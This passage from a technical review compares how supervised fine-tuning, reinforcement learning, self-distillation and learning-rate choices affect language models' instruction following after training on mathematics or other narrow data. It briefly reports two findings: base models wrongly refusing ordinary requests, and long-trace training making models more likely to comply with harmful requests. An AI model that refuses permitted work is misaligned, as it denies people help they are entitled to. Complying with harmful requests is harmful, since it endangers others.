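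The model trained on chess, by contrast, answered nearly every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If most training answers start with a move such as "1. e4", a model can lower its loss by making that move likely after any prompt. Once it has written the first move, the most probable continuation is the rest of a game. GSM8K solutions begin in many ways, depending on the problem, so no single opening becomes likely after every prompt.

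The same mechanism might explain why Tang and colleagues' nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Neither team tested this explanation, for example by varying how the training answers begin. If it is correct, developers should worry more about uniform training answers than about a narrow subject.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then asked how small a change could make a base model follow instructions. They left Llama-2's weights alone and adjusted its probabilities with a short program. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, they computed

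$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program gives each token a score $r$, which multiplies the token's probability by $e^r$ before this rescaling. It has three rules:

- The token that ends a reply gains 15 points for every 250 tokens written, in proportion to length. After 50 tokens its score is 3, which multiplies its probability by about 20, and after 100 tokens the factor is about 400.
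- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score throughout. For example, "I" has −5, which divides its probability by about 150, and "should" has −6, because base models often used such words to refuse requests wrongly. Exclamation marks, line breaks and some formatting symbols have +1.
- Any token that already appears in the reply loses 1.5 points, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

With all three rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-trained model, about the same as after training on GSM8K. The win rate fell to 16.3% without the fixed scores, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and 10.4% without the rule that ends replies. Ending replies at the right point therefore seems to account for much of the difference between a base model and a simple chat model.

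The rules contain no information about what any request means, so the base model must have supplied all of it. However, the experiment doesn't show that GSM8K training changes a model in the same way. It also shows that a model can reach a 24% win rate without reliably giving good answers. In one sample, the rule-based model responded to the question about state names with general facts about the United States. The researchers considered only one of the three replies they printed a good answer.

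### The contrast with LLaMA

After training on GSM8K solutions alone, LLaMA-7B scored only 2.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This may not contradict Hewitt and colleagues' results, because the untuned LLaMA might have scored even lower. Several differences between the experiments could also have favoured Hewitt and colleagues' models.

The LLaMA models were trained on many more examples, counting repeats. Hewitt and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 GSM8K examples for between 5 and 20 epochs, a total of 5,000 to 20,000. Dong and colleagues trained the LLaMA models on about 110,000 solutions for three epochs, a total of about 330,000. More training on one format might well make a model less likely to reply in other ways, but neither study reports conversation scores after different amounts of mathematics-only training.

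Hewitt and colleagues also chose the length of training by its effect on conversation. They tried 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 epochs and kept the number that gave the best AlpacaEval win rate on a separate set of 56 requests. This is reasonable for testing whether narrow data can produce a conversational model. But a developer would more likely choose the length that gave the best mathematics score, and might get a model that converses less well. Hewitt and colleagues don't report how many GSM8K problems their models solved, so their results cannot show how much either ability suffers when the length of training is chosen to favor the other.

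The conversation scores also measure different things. A model could win a quarter of its comparisons against the modest model that Hewitt and colleagues used and still get low ratings on MT-Bench, where half of the questions are follow-ups.

Dong and colleagues' 7B model scored higher in conversation after training on code than after training on mathematics, but both of Hewitt and colleagues' models scored higher after training on mathematics. The particular examples in a dataset may therefore matter more than its subject.

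### Longer training on reasoning traces

A newer study, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), used far more mathematics than Hewitt and colleagues did and tested its models repeatedly during training. Qihan Ren and colleagues trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems for eight epochs. Qwen3-32B wrote a long reasoning trace and a final solution for each problem, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers.

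The researchers measured conversational ability with IFEval and the AlpacaEval requests. They scored the AlpacaEval replies with a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. These scores have no fixed scale, so they are useful only for comparing models. For both tests, the researchers removed the thinking and scored only the final reply. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base, and the figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

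| Epochs completed | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward | Tokens per IFEval response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 64.2% | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 35.6% | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 0.5 | 39.1% | 45.4% | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 58.2% | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 61.7% | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 65.9% | 1.32 | 4,200 |
| 8 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 1.49 | 3,800 |

Both conversation scores collapsed within the first quarter of an epoch, then recovered and ended above their starting values. Responses during the collapse averaged 28,300 tokens, and generation stopped at 32,768, so many responses probably hit the limit while the model was still thinking. The model had learned to write long explorations but not to finish them. The low scores may therefore reflect its failure to stop more than its grasp of instructions.

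A developer who watched only the mathematics score could easily stop training while the model was still worse at following instructions than when it started. After half an epoch, the model had made almost half of its eventual gain on AIME, but its IFEval score was still 19 points below the starting value.

Early stopping may also explain part of the 27-point fall in IFEval that Huan and colleagues found in the same base model. Ren and colleagues argue that the training in that study was too short. When they trained for just one epoch, IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, it fell to 40.5%, and a second epoch at that rate raised it only to 41.6%.

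Recovery was less complete in some other models. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, from a different developer, fell from 51.1% to 33.9% on IFEval in the first half epoch and ended at 46.9%. Its AlpacaEval reward rose from −0.84 to 0.93 over the full training, so its replies became more appealing overall, but it followed precise instructions less well than before. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base gained 18 points on AIME but fell 13 points on IFEval, to 42.3%. The paper's general claim that performance eventually surpasses the base model is therefore too strong for IFEval.

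### Repetition and overfitting

Training for eight epochs increases both the amount of training and the repetition of examples. Ren and colleagues separated these effects by training Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways, each with 640 updates to the weights. The runs in the second and third rows of the table also used the same total number of examples, counting repeats.

| Different examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
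|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 63.4% | 1.10 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 59.8% | 0.93 |

Training for eight epochs on about 2,500 examples worked better for both mathematics and conversation than training for one epoch on all 20,480, probably because long traces are hard to learn and a single pass ends while the model is still recovering. A larger variety of examples still helped when the number of epochs was the same, although that run also processed eight times as much data. The two runs that processed less data left the IFEval score slightly below the base model's 64.2%, while the AlpacaEval reward rose in all three.

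Ren and colleagues then tried to make the model overfit, or learn its training examples so closely that it did worse elsewhere. Doubling the training to 16 epochs did little harm when the learning rate declined gradually towards the end, as in the standard runs. The model finished with an IFEval score of 65.6% and an AlpacaEval reward of 1.41. With a constant learning rate, its IFEval score peaked at 67.0% after ten epochs and fell to 60.9% by the end.

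Doubling that constant learning rate as well caused clear damage. The IFEval score never returned to its starting value and was down to 46.6% after 12 epochs, when the AlpacaEval reward was −1.76. The AIME score also fell, from 56.7% after four epochs to 37.0% at the end. Responses again grew longer as the scores dropped. In this experiment, a developer tracking only AIME would have noticed the overfitting but missed the early collapse in conversation, because the AIME score had already risen to 26.0% by then. The developer could have seen a warning in the easier MATH problems, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 69.4% at the same point.

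### The same questions with different answers

The most informative comparison in the study uses three datasets with the same questions but different answers. The first contains the long traces and final solutions described above. The second drops the exploratory traces and keeps the final solutions, which explain the steps clearly. The third uses human-written solutions from the public NuminaMath collection. These are usually short and sometimes omit steps.

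A further dataset uses different questions. It has long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs:

| Training data | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
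| Long traces with solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Clean short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

The three datasets with identical questions produced both the best and the worst conversation scores in the table. Training on mathematics cannot explain the decline with NuminaMath, since the same problems with better answers led to a large improvement. The AlpacaEval rewards followed the same order in Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM. For the 14-billion-parameter model, two other reward models also ranked the clean solutions first and NuminaMath last.

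Countdown is narrower than ordinary mathematics, yet its traces raised the AlpacaEval reward almost as much as the mathematics traces. With long traces for programming problems, scores showed a similar early fall and recovery and ended even higher, at 73.7% on IFEval and 1.76 on AlpacaEval. In these experiments, the form and quality of the answers affected conversational ability more than the subject did.

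Training on the clean solutions caused almost none of the early collapse seen with long traces. After half an epoch, the model had an AlpacaEval reward of 1.97, close to its final score, and its average IFEval response had shrunk from 3,700 tokens to about 600. This resembles Hewitt and colleagues' finding that much of the gain came from a rule for ending replies.

But clean solutions raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by only 2.3 points, compared with 51.3 for long traces. The larger gain came with somewhat weaker conversation scores, and long traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

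Ren and colleagues attribute the poor NuminaMath results to low answer quality, but the Qwen3-32B solutions they used for comparison also differ in style. Qwen3-32B is a chat model, so its solutions show how a chat model organises and explains an answer. Testing careful solutions by people and flawed ones by Qwen3-32B would separate the effects of quality and style, but the study includes neither. Human authorship alone probably isn't the problem, since people wrote the GSM8K solutions that improved conversation in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments.

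*MathAgent* partly tests whether the choice of problems matters. It trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 problems from each of several sources, including NuminaMath, with one model writing all the solutions. The NuminaMath version scored 67.3% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, down from 69.7%, and 73.8% on MMLU, down from 74.3%. Models trained on the other sources scored within about a point of it on both tests. The choice of problems therefore made little difference when the same model wrote every solution, but the amount of training was small and neither test measures conversation.

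These results don't show what the same data would do to a chat model. Ren and colleagues started from base models to study newly acquired abilities separately from the loss of old ones. A base model can gain a great deal from seeing thousands of clear, complete answers, but a chat model can already write them. It also has habits from its earlier training that mathematics solutions don't exercise, and the fall in Mistral-7B-Instruct's error-analysis score in the *MathChat* experiments suggests that those habits can weaken.

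The study also has no comparison with the released chat version of Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear how close a reward of 2.11 comes to that of a fully trained chat model. The AlpacaEval and IFEval prompts are single requests, so they do not test whether the trained models could sustain a longer conversation.

### Model size

Small models gained less from long traces. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics traces for eight epochs. Each cell gives the scores before and after training, from a single run.

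| Parameters | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward | Tokens per IFEval response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7% → 5.0% | 35.0% → 33.7% | −4.99 → −2.53 | 14,800 → 10,500 |
| 4 billion | 11.0% → 30.7% | 49.2% → 47.7% | −2.21 → 0.05 | 10,200 → 7,500 |
| 8 billion | 12.0% → 47.7% | 54.8% → 56.6% | −0.13 → 0.92 | 3,300 → 4,900 |
| 14 billion | 14.7% → 66.0% | 64.2% → 68.9% | 0.53 → 1.42 | 3,700 → 3,900 |

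The researchers conclude that large models learn to reason by training on the traces, while small ones mostly copy the traces' length. Their examples support this. On one number theory problem, the smallest model listed the right candidates early, then kept saying it should check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. When a user asked about learning badminton, the smallest model kept restating the rules, drifted into equipment and playing surfaces, and borrowed scoring terms from tennis. The largest model gave a focused explanation with one minor error.

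The conversation scores are less clear-cut. IFEval improved only in the two larger models, but the AlpacaEval reward rose at every size, and rose most in the two smallest models because they started low. Other properties of the base model matter besides its size. InternLM has more parameters than any of these four models but was worse at mathematics before training than even the smallest, and it gained less on AIME than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did.

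The small models' difficulties came largely from the format of the answers. When Ren and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the clean short solutions instead, its IFEval score rose from 35.0% to 40.6% and its AlpacaEval reward rose from −4.99 to 0.36. Its average IFEval response shrank from 14,800 tokens to 657. The 4-billion-parameter model also improved, to 55.9% on IFEval and 1.43 on AlpacaEval.

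## Experiments that vary the training method and settings

Ren and colleagues varied the answers in their training data but always used SFT, so their results don't show whether another training method would do less harm. Researchers have tested this by training copies of one model on the same problems with different methods. More recent experiments also vary the learning rate and suggest that unsuitable settings caused much of the damage that earlier researchers attributed to imitation.

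### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In the best-known comparison, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned by SFT, one to reproduce Qwen3-32B's long reasoning traces and the other to reproduce the direct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. The third learned by reinforcement learning (RL). It wrote its own solutions, and the researchers rewarded those that reached the correct answer.

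They used a common RL algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, in this case 16. Each solution earns a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then gives it a weight that depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

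| Test | Base model | SFT on long traces | SFT on direct solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

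The RL copy gained slightly more in mathematics than the copy trained on long traces, and it did not get worse on any of the other tests in the table. Its IFEval score rose by 0.8 points, but the standard error is about 1.6 points because the test contains 834 instructions, so RL preserved instruction following but did not clearly improve it. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that penalty cannot explain the result.

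Some of the differences probably reflect the form of the answers. In HaluEval, the model chooses between two verdicts, so guessing should give about 50%, and a score of 2.3% means that the model rarely produced a usable verdict. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on long traces, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. CoQA scores also depend on the form of the answers, so the increase from 10.0 to 28.2 with RL may be mainly due to shorter or better formatted answers.

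The 27-point fall in IFEval is stronger evidence of harm, but it is hard to explain. Reasoning text mixed into the replies could have broken some instructions, such as a ban on commas, but the copy trained on direct solutions scored about as low. Huan and colleagues' short training run of 1.5 epochs is not an obvious explanation either, because training on short solutions improved IFEval in the same base model in Ren and colleagues' experiment, with almost no early collapse. The two teams generated their short solutions differently, as one used a model with its thinking mode off and the other removed the thinking from finished answers.

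When Huan and colleagues compared SFT with RL, they also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT (5×10⁻⁵) than for RL (10⁻⁶). They matched the number of times each copy saw a problem, but the RL copy wrote 16 solutions each time, about 1.1 million in all, while the SFT copies processed about 70,000. Experimenters often use much lower rates for RL, but the difference in rates makes it impossible to tell how much of the retention came from RL and how much from smaller updates.

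Longer SFT can also produce results much like those of RL. After eight epochs on long traces, Ren and colleagues' model scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, and its IFEval score had risen by almost five points. Its gain in mathematics was larger than the RL copy's. This shows that SFT on another model's solutions need not damage instruction following in this base model. It doesn't show that SFT is better than RL, because the two results come from separate studies with different problem sets.

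RL's benefits outside mathematics are also less consistent than the table suggests. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models by RL on single domains and tested them on others. The gains carried over inconsistently, and some disappeared in domains that require a different kind of reasoning. There is therefore better evidence that RL preserves existing abilities than that it improves unrelated ones.

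### Training on the model's own text

RL differs from SFT in using rewards and in training on text the model has just written. In a later version of their paper, Huan and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the second difference, which is called on-policy training. They conclude that it is the key to carrying improvements into other domains, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning.

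A plausible reason is that a model usually assigns fairly high probability to its own text, so learning from it tends to require modest changes. A solution by another model may contain many tokens to which the learner assigns low probability, and those tokens add most to the SFT loss. SFT also trains the model to continue partial answers it didn't write, although in use it has to continue its own.

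*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) likewise argues that RL forgets less because it is on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by varying the RL algorithm and the freshness of the training text. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, could retain abilities as well as GRPO, so GRPO's way of weighting solutions was not essential. The paper also tested SFT on answers the model generated itself. The model still forgot severely when all the answers were generated in advance by the starting model, but it forgot less when it generated new answers at the start of each epoch. SFT on text from an RL run also reduced forgetting, although RL itself remained the most effective.

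These results show that training on self-written text does not protect a model if the text is out of date. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a similar case, in which SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered its IFEval score. Such data is on-policy only at the start. Once updates have changed the model, it is in effect imitating an earlier version of itself.

A practical disadvantage of on-policy RL is that the reward doesn't identify the mistake in a wrong answer. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem, and the reward marks this as wrong without showing whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made a slip in the arithmetic. RL also needs a way to score answers. Mathematics has answer keys, but many other tasks have only examples of good answers.

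### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method that learns from example answers but trains on the model's own text. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The model acts as both student and teacher, and only the teacher sees the example answer. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student receives a prompt $x$ and writes its own answer $\hat{y}$.
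2. The teacher receives the same prompt together with the example answer $y^*$. At each position in the student's answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.

At position $t$, let $p_t$ be the student's probabilities for the next token and $q_t$ the teacher's. For a student answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is

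$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{w} q_t(w)\,\log\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)}$$

The inner sum, which runs over every possible token $w$, is the KL divergence. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Training averages the loss over the answers that the student writes. After each update, the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ move slightly toward the student's weights $\theta$, becoming $(1-\alpha)\bar\theta + \alpha\theta$, where $\alpha$ is typically 0.01 or 0.05.

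Suppose the student answers a chemistry question in its usual style but makes a mistake in the second step. The teacher has a correct solution in its prompt, so it should give the right continuation a higher probability at that point. Elsewhere, the two may largely agree, so the student has little to change. The student can therefore learn the correction without copying the example's wording or length. The method depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the loss also treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, so the student will follow the teacher even where the example has misled the teacher.

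Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested SDFT on new skills and new knowledge. In one experiment, a single model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier skills and its unrelated abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) later used the same setting to train the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one skill, choosing software tools and filling in their inputs. SDFT raised the model's accuracy from 41.24% to 67.35%, while its average on six general tests fell only from 64.97% to 64.39%. SFT at a high learning rate reached the same tool-use accuracy, but the general average fell to 54.26%.

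SDFT differs from SFT in both its training text and its targets. SFT treats the example's next token as the only correct one, while the SDFT teacher spreads probability over several tokens. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). GCD keeps the teacher's spread of probabilities but applies it to the example answer, so the student never writes anything during training. The table gives results for the tool-use task. Cells with three figures show the scores after SFT, SDFT and GCD, in that order.

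| Starting model | Tool use before | Tool use after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 | 60.8 / 55.7 / 66.3 | 53.3 | 40.3 / 41.2 / 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 | 66.0 / 35.1 / 67.0 | 54.0 | 46.1 / 53.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 | 62.9 / 60.8 / 71.1 | 41.1 | 29.2 / 33.4 / 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 | 62.9 / 63.9 / 65.0 | 40.8 | 33.1 / 17.1 / 32.2 |

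GCD gave the best results on the new task in all four models, but its IFEval score was lower than SFT's in three of them, so spreading the target over several tokens did little to protect instruction following. SDFT had the highest IFEval score in three models, which fits the view that training on the student's own text helps. But in one of these, the Llama model, tool-use accuracy fell well below its starting level, so the good retention there is not much reason to use SDFT. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SDFT reduced the IFEval score by almost 24 points, three times as much as SFT did.

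Zhu and colleagues suspect that SDFT works poorly when the student's answers are often wrong, because the teacher must then evaluate text unlike anything in the example. They found it ineffective for learning facts that were almost entirely new to the model. SDFT may be better suited to a chat model that already solves many mathematics problems, but these experiments did not include mathematics as a new task.

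### SFT at lower learning rates

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiments behind the case for on-policy training and looked for better SFT settings. They argue that changing the settings greatly reduces forgetting, which would be unexpected if SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. As they note, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had already found that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general abilities while giving similar results on the new task.

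Two SFT runs on the tool-use task each lasted two epochs. The first used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and 64 examples per update, and the second, gentler run used 10⁻⁵ and 16 examples. The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on the six general tests. The gap was larger still for instruction following, where the IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% in the first run and to 69.9% in the gentler one. SDFT scored 69.1% on IFEval, no better than the gentler SFT run.

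Joshi and colleagues then returned to Chen and colleagues' setting, in which two Llama chat models learn either MMLU's multiple-choice questions or IFEval's instructions. The table shows the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests. The original SFT settings come from Chen and colleagues' released training script.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
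|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

Changing the learning rate and batch size removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. In the larger model, SFT with gentler settings retained about as much as GRPO. GRPO still had an advantage in the smaller model, where it lost almost nothing on the other tests. A penalty for moving away from the starting model may have helped GRPO. This penalty was active in every GRPO case except the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MMLU, and SFT had no such penalty.

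These reruns weaken the claim that off-policy training necessarily causes severe forgetting. They also make some earlier experiments harder to interpret. If Chen and colleagues used similarly aggressive settings when they trained models on self-written answers, those settings might also have caused part of the forgetting they observed.

### Choosing settings for gain and retention

Developers commonly choose the settings that score highest on the new task, which can select a model that has forgotten a great deal. To include retention in the choice, Joshi and colleagues defined two measures:

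$$\Delta_L = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{trained}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{start}})$$

$$\Delta_R = \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{trained}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{start}})$$

The gain $\Delta_L$ is the change in accuracy on the new task. The retention measure $\Delta_R$ is the change in average accuracy on tests of earlier abilities, so a negative value means forgetting. The main rule is to choose the settings with the largest $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. Another is to choose the settings with the largest gain among those that keep forgetting within a limit, such as two points.

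The researchers applied these rules to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three new tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar examination. They tried seven learning rates from 5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ with three batch sizes. They measured how well the model retained its existing abilities on nine kinds of test, including mathematics, code, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. The table shows the results under the main rule. The model scored 73.3% on IFEval before training.

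| New task | Method | Gain | Average fall on nine tests | IFEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 64.2% |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 57.7% |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 65.8% |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 60.6% |
| Law | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 50.4% |
| Law | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 50.0% |

SFT and SDFT gave similar overall results on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on law, particularly at preserving the model's mathematical ability. MATH accuracy fell by about 19 points after SFT on law and by only two after SDFT. With SDFT, a wider range of learning rates gave large gains without severe forgetting, though the learning rate still had to be chosen carefully. Training with SDFT took about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT.

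For chemistry, choosing settings by performance on the new task alone would have raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1. For law, no SFT setting combined a large gain with little forgetting. With forgetting limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. A low learning rate therefore does not always eliminate the trade-off.

### Instruction following after careful selection

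For a developer who cares about conversation, the averages are too favourable. IFEval scores fell by seven to 23 points in every selected model, and they fell further with SDFT than with SFT when the models were trained on chemistry or tool use. After SFT on chemistry, a nine-point fall in IFEval lowered the average of the nine tests by only one point, and a six-point rise in coding offset much of that loss.

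This outcome is likely when the selection rule gives equal weight to the new task and the whole set of earlier abilities. Under that rule, losing nine points on IFEval counts as much as losing one point on chemistry. A rule with different priorities could have selected the gentler tool-use run, which used half the learning rate of the selected run and scored about four points higher on IFEval but about three points lower on tool use.

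At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form replies, but by three to eight points on tests with fixed options. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the training may damage a model's ability to produce suitable answers more than its underlying knowledge. They ran their version of IFEval without the special markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply, so those scores may differ from what a user of a chat product would experience.

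The researchers looked for a warning sign that would not require tests of earlier abilities, but neither the training loss nor the size of the change in the weights distinguished the damaged models from the others. They did find ways to reduce the amount of testing. Average scores on MMLU, MATH and one safety test led to the same choices of configuration as the full set of nine tests. A search that started with the smallest batch size and lowered the learning rate whenever forgetting exceeded two points needed four configurations instead of 21. It found the best configuration for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score for law. A developer concerned with conversation would do better to include IFEval or graded replies, because the configurations chosen with either set of tests included some with large falls in IFEval.

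### Why the learning-rate results seem to conflict

Ren and colleagues' results for long mathematics traces seem to contradict the advice to lower the learning rate. When they cut the rate from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ in a one-epoch run, the final IFEval score was 40.5% instead of 54.3%. In Joshi and colleagues' tool-use runs, the same cut accompanied a rise from 40.1% to 69.9%.

One difference is the amount of training, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size along with the learning rate, which increased the number of updates from about 126 to 506, so their gentler run did about 80% as much training as the aggressive one. Ren and colleagues lowered the learning rate without adding updates (one epoch at their standard batch size contains 80), so their low-rate run did only a fifth as much training. Their result may show the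 effect of stopping too soon rather than of making small updates.

Stopping training early matters more for long traces than for short answers. A lower learning rate could prolong the early phase in which Ren and colleagues' models wrote long explorations without finishing them. The chemistry, law and tool-use answers were much shorter, and the model had less of a new format to learn before it could answer normally.

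The starting models also differed in what they had to learn and what they could lose. Joshi and colleagues started with a chat model, and keeping its weights close to their starting values preserved its habits. With a base model, smaller weight changes may limit improvement as well as damage.

Very high learning rates did harm in both studies. At a constant 10⁻⁴, Ren and colleagues' model eventually became worse at mathematics and instruction following, and the same peak rate caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' runs. Both studies also found that more training at a moderate rate can be harmless. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, for example, a third epoch at a low rate slightly improved chemistry scores and barely affected retention.

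However, undertraining does not fully explain the drop Huan and colleagues observed. Their SFT copies received about 138 updates at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, compared with 80 at the same rate in Ren and colleagues' one-epoch run. Yet the copy trained on long traces lost 27 points on IFEval, while Ren and colleagues' run lost ten. Batch size, the choice of problems or the treatment of reasoning text in scoring could account for the rest of the drop.

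None of these teams ran a direct test, which would train one chat model on both short solutions and long mathematics traces, at several learning rates, with enough updates at each rate for the scores to stabilise. So far, the case for low learning rates is strongest for chat models learning short answers. A developer using long traces has reason to check conversation scores throughout training before blaming either the learning rate or the method.

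## Comparisons of released models before and after fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a mathematics model has chosen its data, training method and settings together, usually to get the best mathematics score. Several research teams have compared such models with their parent models. These comparisons can't isolate the cause of a change, but they show how large the effects are in models that people download.

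### Eight mathematics models and their parents

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues compared eight popular mathematics models with the Qwen2.5 chat models they were built from. All eight were trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on English reasoning traces. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Test | Parent models | Mathematics models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
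| MathIF: correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| MathIF: every format instruction followed | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| MathIF: both | 21.1 | 15.1 |
| MGSM: answer labelled in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which adds instructions about form, such as writing only in lowercase, to mathematics problems. MGSM contains grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages. The score here is how often the model introduced its result with the word for "answer" in the language of the question.

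In the MathIF results, the mathematics models solved many more problems than their parent models but gave fewer replies that were both correct and in the requested form. The only exception was the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which gave more such replies than its parent. In one example, the prompt asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, with the reply in lowercase. The parent model used lowercase but got the answer wrong, while the mathematics model found the right remainder but used normal capitalization and called the remainder "R".

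On MathIF, the mathematics models' compliance with the format instructions fell by 29 points. 3.7% of their replies ran out of tokens, became repetitive or grew too long for later use, so these failures can explain only a small part of the decline.

The average covers eight models fine-tuned from only three parent models, and four of the eight come from the same 7-billion-parameter chat model. Half of the eight belong to the OpenThinker family, which Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* as trained on a broad mix of data. The results therefore apply better to models trained to reason at length, mostly about mathematics, than to models trained purely on mathematics.

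Eight programming models lost even more on IFEval, where their average score fell from 75.0% to 45.1%. One 14-billion-parameter model fell by 73.4 points on CoQA, the test of questions about a short passage. The programming models generated an average of 13,000 tokens before finishing a CoQA reply, although most reference answers are only a few words long.

### Three nutrition models

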